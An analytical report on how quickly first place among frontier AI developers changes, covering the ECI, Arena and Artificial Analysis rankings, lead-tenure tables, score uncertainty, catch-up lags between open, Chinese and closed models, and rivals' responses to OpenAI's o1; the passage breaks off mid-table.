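# How quickly the order of leading AI developers can change, and how to judge rivals' ability to respond

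## What AI developers compete with and what it means to lead

A frontier developer is a company whose best artificial intelligence (AI) model is at or near the highest capability reached so far. The handful of frontier developers sell access to general-purpose models, which write text and software, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. A single release can change the order of these companies. According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the industry, OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next longest lead lasted a little over three months.

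A buyer, investor or official who relies on today's ranking of AI developers needs to know how long a lead lasts and what rivals can do in that time. Both depend on how companies make their models and on what kind of lead it is.

### How developers make a frontier model

Developers start by collecting text, images and code, removing duplicates and filtering out harmful material. In the next stage, pretraining, they run this material through a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The network predicts what comes next in the data, and the training software adjusts the weights after each error. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a predictor on a very large body of data, and regards most other techniques in the field as ways of harnessing the result. According to the *International AI Safety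 Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but needs more work before it makes a useful product.

That work is post-training. Some of it is further training on chosen examples, such as a large set of medical images. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Sometimes the reward depends on human preferences. In mathematics and programming, it can depend on whether the answer is correct, which software can often check. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification.

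The division into two stages affects how fast a rival can respond. The standard measure of a base model is its pretraining loss, roughly how badly it predicts text, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. So a company can make its product much better without changing its base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger pretraining runs. A rival that already has a strong base model may be able to respond without pretraining a new one.

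Before release, the developer adds a chat interface, web access, safety filters and anything else the product needs. Most leading companies then keep the weights on servers they control and sell access. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". A developer can also use a model only internally. A reserve model is a finished or nearly finished model that its developer has not released, and outsiders often learn of one only when the company chooses to mention it.

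### The four inputs

Developers compete with compute, methods, data and staff. Compute is the stock of AI chips and the data centres that house and power them. Developers use the same chips both for research and training and for inference, which means running finished models for customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Total compute therefore overstates what a company with many customers has left for research. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They obtain it through compute supply agreements, which are contracts that give a developer chips or data-centre capacity for a stated period.

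Methods are the designs, training recipes and engineering knowledge that turn compute into a good model. Their spread from leaders to followers, called diffusion, happens through publication, staff moves, reverse engineering and leaks, and companies try to slow it down. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". However, Pachocki published OpenAI's internal loss figures, while acknowledging that they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, because he judged shared safety measures more urgent.

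Data includes the raw material for pretraining, the examples and tasks for post-training, and, increasingly, the outputs of other models. Distillation is training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. It can take very few resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. But distillation requires a stronger model to copy from, so although it helps a follower approach the frontier, it cannot by itself take a developer past it.

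Staff are the researchers and engineers who choose the experiments and make them work. AI now does part of that job, which makes staff and compute harder to separate. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, ranked the laboratories on research automation separately from talent. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research is done by AI and how they allocate their compute. These figures would make the inputs far easier to compare between companies.

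The inputs change at very different speeds. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates this speed for compute at each scale of investment. Only rough orders of magnitude are possible for the other three inputs.

| Input | Change | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Methods or data | A rival obtains a leaked file | Days |
| Methods | A rival works out an undisclosed technique | Months |
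| Data | A developer builds a new set of training tasks | Weeks to months |
| Staff | A company hires one senior researcher | Weeks to months |
| Staff | A company rebuilds a research team | A year or more |
| Compute | A developer rents a modest number of chips | Close to zero |
| Compute | A developer buys tens of thousands of chips | About half a year |
| Compute | A company builds a data centre | One to two years |
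| Compute | A company builds a very large data centre with its power supply | Two to three years |
| Compute | A manufacturer builds a new advanced chip factory | Four to five years |

A leaked file takes days to reach a rival, but the rival still needs time to understand it and train a model with it, so the time in the first row is a minimum.

The data-centre figures may already be too long for the fastest builders. Epoch AI's page *AI data centers* now reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), also using Epoch AI's data, gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years. Build times depend heavily on which milestone is counted. Epoch AI dates first operation from the first sign of live electrical load, and separately records when a site reaches one gigawatt, about the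 output of a large nuclear power plant. xAI, now part of SpaceX, has the quickest cases. It finished its first Colossus cluster of over 100,000 chips in 122 days, and in May 2026 Quartz (2026) gave 12 months as the projected time for Colossus 2 to reach a gigawatt. Even 12 months is longer than any model since GPT-4 has stayed first on Epoch AI's index.

### Who the developers are

As of December 2026, the main American developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta Superintelligence Labs (Muse) and SpaceXAI (Grok). Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) identifies these five as the developers with the most compute. It also counts the leading Chinese laboratories as frontier developers because they compete on capability with fewer resources. Chinese companies include Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and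 Z.ai (GLM). Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

### Four meanings of "leading"

Late in 2026, two commentators each called the contest a two-horse race but named different pairs of leaders, largely because they gave weight to different facts. On 26 November, Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, chose Anthropic and OpenAI after comparing their models, revenue and valuations. On 4 December, Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, chose Anthropic and Google because he gave most weight to access to capital and to Google's ownership of its chips, cloud and distribution.

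Leading usually means having the best released model, and which developer that is depends on the ranking, an ordering of models or developers by one stated measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model. Parekh found that the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were tied on the ECI at about 174. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists them as the top two in a report of 17 November. Neither met the standard Epoch AI would expect of an employee when it tried them on its own work, so first place on an index shows only relative strength.

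Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, had a different leader in the same month. In the week of 16 to 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1,503, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly table from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The site cautions that the votes reflect taste more than ability and that small differences amount to ties. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) reported that a third ranking, the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, also had Google first at the start of the month, one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Souissi also observed that OpenAI's models did better in standardised tests than in users' votes. A model's or developer's tenure is the time it stays first on a given ranking, and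 it is hard to interpret without knowing which ranking it refers to.

Outsiders can hardly rank developers' best unreleased models. Parekh, reading values from OpenAI's chart, put an internal OpenAI model at a loss of about 0.73, against 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra (lower is better). In Anthropic's August risk report, an unreleased "Model 2" scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for its Mythos 5 model, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. These results show that each company had an internal model ahead of its own products, but not which company was ahead of the other, since the two tests have nothing in common. Even loss figures are not directly comparable between developers that measure them on different data.

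The leader can also depend on whether companies are ranked by revenue or by use. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $10 billion, by Pejic's figures, and Anthropic had 55% of business spending on direct programming access to language models. But ChatGPT remained dominant among consumers, and Epoch AI put OpenAI's users at around one billion. Google is hard to rank by either measure because it sells much of its business AI inside wider office and cloud packages.

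The last meaning of leading is having the most compute. Epoch AI measures a developer's compute as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. The estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million, so OpenAI probably had more than Google DeepMind, but this is not certain. OpenAI almost certainly had more than Anthropic at that date. These figures are almost a year old, and Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

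No single developer therefore led on every measure in November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic shared first place on ECI, Google was first in users' votes, and Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI. OpenAI had the largest consumer following and had probably started the year with the most compute. These positions influence one another, since revenue pays for chips and chips help developers build better models. But Anthropic began 2026 with roughly two thirds of OpenAI's compute and was level with it on ECI by November, so Pejic's claim that cash often translates linearly into model quality looks too strong.

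### Lag, catch-up and response

The distance between two developers is easiest to grasp as time, but people often confuse two ways of measuring it. One is calendar lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones, an average gap of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The lag varies by subject. On a cybersecurity version of the index, Epoch's October figure was six to seven months.

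Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level. Suppose the leader took four months to gain those 8 points. A follower that gains 4 points a month would close the gap in two months, and one that gains 1 point a month would need eight. The calendar lag is four months in both cases because it depends only on how fast the leader moved in the past.

In practice, the leader keeps advancing and the follower changes its plans in response. Response capacity is what a rival can do about a new lead, and how soon, given its models, compute, data, staff and money. For example, after Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an internal memo that the company would release a new reasoning model as early as the following week, and that it was ahead of Gemini 3 in internal tests. The Decoder's *Altman memo* describes the release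 as part of a company-wide effort called "Code Red", which pushed other projects aside. Because the tests were OpenAI's own, they are weak evidence that the model was better, but they are good evidence that OpenAI could respond quickly, since a company with a model in reserve can do so in days or weeks. A company that had to begin with pretraining would need months, and one that first had to build a data centre would probably need more than a year.

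The harm from responding late to a rival's advance depends on the response window, the period in which a developer can still respond and regain its position. The length of this window depends partly on customers. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* reported that corporate technology teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could switch as the order changed. A developer that falls behind for a quarter can still win such customers back, but if a customer has signed a three-year contract with a rival, the developer may have to wait until it ends.

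## Measuring a lead and turning it into months

Rankings measure a lead in points, but contracts, budgets and construction schedules are planned in months, so estimating how long a lead may last requires converting points into months. The conversion takes four steps, and a different choice at almost any of them can change the result by several months.

### Step 1: choose a ranking

Individual benchmarks wear out, because the best models eventually answer nearly every question correctly. The ECI gets round this by combining many benchmarks, 41 of them in Epoch AI's *Overview* and more than 50 by June 2026. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, a statistical model estimates the capability of each AI model and the difficulty of each benchmark from the same collection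 of results. It also estimates a slope for each benchmark, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. In simplified form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.2, a model five points above the difficulty should score about 73%, and one ten points above it about 88%.

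Two models that took different tests can be placed on the same scale if other models took both sets of tests. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models came out almost 14 months apart, in June 2024 and August 2025, so the best score rose by one point about every three weeks in that period.

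A single overall score makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. This is enough to justify a general index, but a model can still lead overall and trail in mathematics or programming. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates the scores using only one field's benchmarks.

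The ECI has other weaknesses. Some of the results behind it come from the developers themselves, and a model with too few public results gets no score. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 through its Glasswing project, had no ECI score. The Substack post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated its score at about 161 by converting from Anthropic's own version of the index. At that score, it would have led the ECI until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April.

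Arena turns its visitors' votes into chess-style ratings. The difference between two models' ratings gives the probability that voters will prefer one to the other (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026, *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*). On the usual chess scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes. In November 2026, first-placed Gemini 4 Carbon led seventh-placed Claude Fable 5.2 by 24 points, so voters would prefer Gemini about 53% of the time.

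The order on Arena also depends on what people ask. Raman and colleagues found that models from Google and Meta were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations but relatively weak in coding and mathematics. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic were relatively strong at following instructions and handling long requests. A shift in visitors' requests could therefore change the leader even if no company released anything.

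Developers can also influence their own ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena had let a few large companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's votes, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

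Private testing can make a company's model look stronger than it is. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and chance moves each rating by about 10 points in either direction (a standard error of 10). The highest-rated version will then appear about 20 points stronger than it is. The top of the table has become more crowded since the study came out, so the same 20 points now move a model up more places. In November 2026, they would cover most of the distance between first and seventh. Fresh votes after release should remove the part of the advantage that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from choosing the version voters happen to like, which may not be the most capable one.

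The third widely used ranking, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, is a weighted average of test scores on a scale from 0 to 100. *Capability Indexes Methodology*, which covers the company's indexes for single professions, states that Artificial Analysis runs every component test itself, so it does not rely on developers' own figures. The main index still depends on which tests the company chooses and how it weights them. scaling01 objects that tests of agents and short programming problems make up 58% of the weight and that the calculation ignores how hard each test is, but considers the index a good guide to everyday usefulness, which may be what a buyer wants.

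The choice of measure matters a great deal for followers. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on 16 July 2026. On 35 benchmarks selected by Moonshot, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. It came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind those two models. But scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5, about the level the American leaders had reached in February. Moonshot's selection contained no tests of long documents and little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

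It is best to choose a ranking that fits the decision, and to do so before looking at who leads it. Arena suits a company that sells a consumer chatbot, and an index of practical tasks suits one that buys software agents. The ECI is useful for measuring lags in months because its scale has no ceiling and its record goes back to early 2023.

### Step 2: count turnover

Epoch AI studied how long models stay first, counting a new leader whenever a model scored higher than every earlier one. GPT-4 led the longest, at 352 days, followed by OpenAI's o1 (98 days), o1-mini (96), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (84) and GPT-5 (61). Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks.

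The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* described this as the lead changing hands 17 times. In many of these cases, however, one OpenAI model replaced another, so grouping the leading models in Epoch AI's tables by developer shows far fewer changes.

| Company in first place | Its leading models | From | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
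| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 12 September 2024 | 194 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 11 December 2025 | More than 180 by mid-June 2026 |

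The company in first place changed eight times after GPT-4's release. The table lists 16 models after GPT-4. It omits Claude Opus 4.6 because OpenAI released the slightly higher-scoring GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day, 5 February 2026, so Anthropic's lead lasted hours at most.

After GPT-4 lost first place, a company's median completed spell in first place was 72 days. But OpenAI held first place for about four fifths of the time between February 2024 and mid-June 2026, and no rival kept it for as long as three months. A customer who always wanted the top-scoring model would have had to switch models about every seven weeks, but one who stayed with OpenAI and took each new release would have had the top-scoring model most of the time.

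This pattern may not have lasted. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were tied at about 174, far above GPT-5.5 Pro's score in June. At least one more model had therefore taken first place, bringing the total since GPT-4 to at least 18. The lead has passed from one company to another at least eight times, and with Anthropic and OpenAI level, a ninth change could depend on a fraction of a point.

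Even the historical count can change, because Epoch AI re-estimates every score when it adds new results. Soon after GPT-5.2 came out, Epoch AI's scores had Gemini 3 Pro ahead of it, 153.99 to 152.03, but by June 2026 the order had reversed. The scores from late May 2026 put Gemini 3.1 Pro first for two weeks in February and March. In June, its score was more than 1.5 points lower and it no longer led in those weeks, which removed two changes of leading company from the count. Someone who bet on the leader in December 2025 could have won or lost depending on when the bet was settled.

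### Step 3: check that the lead is real

In June 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.29 (interval 158.43 to 170.30) and Claude Fable 5 a score of 161.00 (interval 158.16 to 169.22). The scores differ by 0.29 points, but each interval is more than 11 points wide.

Both intervals reach about three points below the score but eight or nine points above it, probably because few benchmarks are hard enough to show how good a top model is. If a model gets almost everything right, the results rule out a much lower capability but not a much higher one.

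A rough calculation shows that a lead of 0.29 points is weak evidence. Suppose the lower limits are the bottom of 90% intervals and the errors of the two scores are independent. Each score then has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the difference between them has one of about 2.5. The probability that GPT-5.5 Pro is really the more capable model is therefore only about 55%.

The errors in the two models' scores are correlated because both models took many of the same tests. If the collection happens to contain unusually easy benchmarks, both scores rise together. Checking whether two intervals overlap is therefore a poor test, since they can overlap even when one model is clearly better. Epoch AI used a better test when it compared open and closed models. It drew benchmark results at random from the full set, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculated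 the whole index. It repeated this many times and counted how often one model beat the other. This method, called a paired bootstrap, cancels out the errors that the two models share. Even if pairing reduced the standard error of the difference to one point, the probability that GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead of Claude Fable 5 would rise only to about 61%.

Recalculation of the index also supports describing OpenAI and Anthropic as tied in June 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose from 159.35 in late May to 161.29 in June, although the model hadn't changed. That rise of almost two points is more than six times its lead over Claude Fable 5.

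A reader without access to the bootstrap samples can use a cruder rule. When Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models, it treated scores within one point as equal. This rule removes Anthropic's first spell from the list of leaders, because Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only about 0.8 points. GPT-4 then leads for 392 days, until GPT-4 Turbo, and the lead passes between companies six times through June 2026 instead of eight. Tenure figures that ignore uncertainty therefore exaggerate how often the order changes, though by this measure not by much.

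### Step 4: turn points into months

Calendar lag is hard to read off directly because new models come out only every few weeks, so there is rarely a past leader with exactly the follower's present score. scaling01 describes three ways round this. Using the nearest leading model above the follower's score gives a lag that is too short, because the frontier had already passed the follower's level when that model came out. Using the nearest one below gives a lag that is too long. The third way is to fit a smooth trend.

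GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, is a good example. It scored 152.72 in Epoch AI's June table. All scores in the comparison below come from that table, because differences between tables from different months would reflect recalculation as well as real progress.

| Method | Point of comparison | Date | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest leader above | Gemini 3 Pro (153.43) | 18 November 2025 | 6.9 months |
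| Nearest leader below | GPT-5 Pro (150.48) | 7 October 2025 | 8.3 months |
| Fitted trend | Line reaches 152.72 | About 1 November 2025 | 7.4 months |

The trend is a straight line through the seven leaders from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, counting only the higher-scoring of the two models released on 5 February. It rises by 1.33 points a month. The estimates from the three methods differ by less than a month and a half, and "about seven months" is a reasonable summary.

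The uncertainty in the score itself is far more serious. The interval for GLM-5.2 runs from 149.02 to 159.70. At the top of that interval, the nearest leader above it is GPT-5.5 Pro and the lag is less than two months, while at the bottom the lag is more than ten months. This range of lags is somewhat too wide, because errors in GLM-5.2's score partly match errors in the scores of the models it is compared with, but the uncertainty is still too large to justify reporting lags to a decimal place.

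A fitted trend also depends on the period it covers. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. A line fitted to both periods would understate the recent pace and so overstate how many months each point represents. The pace may have increased again. The best score rose from about 161 in April 2026 to about 174 in mid-November, or roughly 1.9 points a month, though recalculation of the index may account for some of this. An eight-point gap equals six months at 1.33 points a month but only a little over four at 1.9, so a lead can shrink in months even when the follower is not catching up in points.

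The choice of index can affect the result more than all these refinements. For Kimi K3, scaling01 calculated the lag behind the American frontier on two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, it was 1.2 to 1.6 months using neighbouring models and 2.9 months using fitted trends. On the ECI, the same methods gave 4.4 to 5.3 months and 6.1 months. If the fitted trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI.

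A scale from 0 to 100 squeezes the best models' scores together, which is part of the problem. scaling01 tried to correct for this by stretching the ends of the Artificial Analysis scale before converting its scores to ECI. The conversion fitted past models well, with 37% smaller errors than a straight line, but it predicted an ECI score of about 158.3 for Kimi K3, when the benchmarks themselves gave 155.5. The remaining difference is probably there because the two indexes test different things, which no formula can correct.

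#### Why eight points became four months

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months from January to late May 2026, which corresponded to a gap of 8 points. It compared the size of that gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But those models came out 8.5 months apart, in August 2025 and April 2026, so four months looks far too short.

GPT-5.5 is a slightly misleading comparison because other models had almost reached its level earlier. GPT-5.4 Pro came within half a point of it on 5 March 2026, less than seven months after GPT-5.

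Much of the rest comes from the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. An open model counted as level with an older leader if it won in at least 5% of the paired bootstrap samples, even if its score was clearly lower. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. At 1.33 points a month, the 5% rule gives the follower an advantage of between two and three points.

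Both answers are legitimate but serve different purposes. Four months is close to the shortest lag consistent with the evidence, so it suits someone worried about how soon a dangerous ability might become freely available. Six months is the better central estimate for someone judging how long a closed model's advantage is likely to last.

### How far behind the followers have been

Published estimates of the lag between AI developers compare different groups, cover different periods and define catching up differently. These differences account for much of the apparent disagreement among the estimates.

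| Follower and leader | Period | Average lag | When the follower has caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open behind closed models | January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months | No statistically significant difference |
| Open behind closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Wins at least 5% of bootstrap samples |
| Open behind closed models | January to May 2026 | 6 months | Has the higher score |
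| Chinese behind US models | 2023 to the end of 2025 | 7 months | Within one ECI point |
| Open behind closed, public tests | 2026 | 4 to 6 months | First reaches the same test score |
| Open behind closed, private tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 months | First reaches the same test score |

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was more precisely 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the later figure is well within that range. The gap in points also barely changed, from 7 to 8. The gap can vary a lot around its average. For a few weeks in the summer of 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

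Chinese models trailed American ones by four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The 14-month lag ran from GPT-4's release to May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched it. The Chinese lag is about twice the earlier open-model lag, even though nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights. One reason is that the open group also includes American models such as Llama. Another is that a tolerance of one point is usually stricter than a test of statistical significance, because the intervals are wide. GLM-5.2's lag of about seven months, calculated from a much later table, is close to the average for Chinese models.

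Lags on private benchmarks deserve more attention than they usually get, because developers cannot see the questions and so cannot train on them, deliberately or by accident. In 2026, open models took roughly 8 to 10 months to match closed models' earlier scores on eight private benchmarks, and roughly 4 to 6 months on nine public ones. For each benchmark, the comparison sets a series of target scores and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each one.

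Companies that tune their models to well-known tests would produce this pattern, and Epoch AI gives such tuning as one reason its four-month figure may be too low. But problems with the private tests could also explain part of the difference. To keep the questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty installation can lower a model's score. Some of the tests are also only partly private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, for example, which might have helped closed models more than open ones. The figure from private tests may therefore be somewhat too high, but only large errors of this kind would bring it down to four months.

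These lags compare released models. If the leading companies hold back their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons, as Epoch AI notes, followers are further behind than public indexes show. The lags also measure how long catching up took in the past, so it could take more or less time in the future.

### Are followers closing in?

The race can become more crowded even if the lag stays at several months, since more companies may be reaching that distance from the leader. Raman and colleagues studied this with Arena ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations, covering March 2024 to September 2026. They used separate ratings for eight kinds of request, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

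Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the first and tenth models shrank by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. This could be partly because a few companies now release many similar models, but the number of separate developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold.

The researchers then asked whether developers improve most where they are furthest behind. Whenever a developer replaced its highest-rated model, they compared two quantities in each category: the old model's gap to the best rival, and the new model's improvement over the old one. They had 106 such replacements by 12 developers. Their equation was, in words:

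improvement = β × gap + the developer's usual progress in that category + the category's general movement that quarter + error

The estimated catch-up coefficient, β, was 0.48, with a standard error of about 0.12. So a developer that was 10 points further behind in a category tended to improve 4.8 points more in that category with its next leading model. The coefficient was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

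Chance can produce a result like this. A model that receives unlucky votes looks further behind than it is, so its successor seems to have improved more than it has. When the researchers corrected for this using Arena's own figures for the uncertainty of each rating, the estimate fell only from 0.487 to 0.480. They also split 116,257 votes into random halves to see how large a false effect chance would create, and found one of about 0.10, which is too small to explain the result.

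The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure, but its size is uncertain. The estimate was 0.50 in one half of the sample and 0.33 in the other. It was 0.46 for releases in 2025 and 0.85 for releases in 2026. Allowing for each release being better or worse across all categories raised it to 0.95, so a forecaster should not treat 0.48 as a constant.

The equation compares a developer's categories with one another over time, after removing its usual progress in each, so the coefficient also doesn't mean that a follower closes half its overall gap with each release. The unit is one replacement of a leading model, which may take two months at one company and a year at another. The gap is measured just before the release, so the rival may have improved again by the following month.

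A developer can trail far behind in a category because its own model is weak there or because the best rival is strong. Raman and colleagues separated the two in an additional test and found that a stronger rival did not predict a stronger new model (the coefficient on the rival's rating was −0.08, with a standard error of 0.12). The study mainly detects companies repairing their own weak points. This is useful evidence that specialised weaknesses do not last, but it gives little support to the idea that a leader's advance by itself makes rivals respond faster.

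The study also does not show why the gaps shrank. It proposes that improvement gets harder as models get better, so followers gain more than leaders from the same investment. It shows mathematically that performance can then converge even while companies keep different strengths. But it states that its data cannot establish that competition on leaderboards caused the convergence, because competition and model development change together. Distillation, published methods, staff moves and growing supplies of chips could also have narrowed the gaps. Ordinary voters may also find it increasingly hard to tell good answers apart, which would bring ratings together even if the models' abilities on hard problems did not converge. The roughly constant gap of 7 or 8 ECI points between open and closed models is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

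Traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers can reach models from many companies, suggests that customers treat the leading models as alternatives to one another. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the text that passed through the service. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of AI developers in use, a measure that gives more weight to those with larger shares, rose 2.7-fold. OpenRouter's customers find it unusually easy to switch, so these figures are weak evidence about companies with long contracts. For customers who can switch freely, though, models several places below the leader have evidently been good enough to be used for a good deal of work.

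## Estimating how long a new architecture or training method stays exclusive

A lead based on one new idea ends when rivals have learned the idea, made it work and finished a model that uses it. For reinforcement learning on reasoning, probably the most important new method since GPT-4, the first rival model appeared after ten weeks, and rivals caught up after six to nine months. Ideas that are hard to detect from the product can probably stay exclusive for longer.

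### Which ideas have changed the order

An architecture is the design of a neural network. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, uses a step called attention to relate every word in a passage to the others at once, whereas the older LSTM (long short-term memory) network reads the words in sequence. Researchers have since made attention much more efficient. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). A training method is a procedure for setting the network's weights, and the same method can work with many architectures.

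New architectures have helped the whole field more than they have helped their inventors. OpenAI used Google's transformer to build its GPT models, including GPT-4, which stayed in first place longer than any other model. Google also published early work on large mixture-of-experts models, a design that the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek later used in open-weight models.

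Reinforcement learning for reasoning did change the order. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and training rewards the chains that end in a correct answer. Figures that Kaplan published in December 2026 come close to isolating the effect. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 with the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but with scores of 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a much better loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the scores come from different test settings, so a gap of a few points means little, but a 15-point gap is large.

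*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that every model to set a new capability record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Late in 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at the companies separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and found that the 2024 speed-up was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled only in late 2025, after which the company caught up. nostalgebraist suspects that both accelerations came from large-scale reasoning training, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI. The more common explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is that coding agents had begun to speed up its research. Public scores are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

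### How rivals answered o1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. In the announcement, OpenAI disclosed that scores rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, but it showed customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. It gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full version.

| Date | Reasoning model | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek R1-Lite-Preview | 69 |
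| 19 December 2024 | Google Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 |
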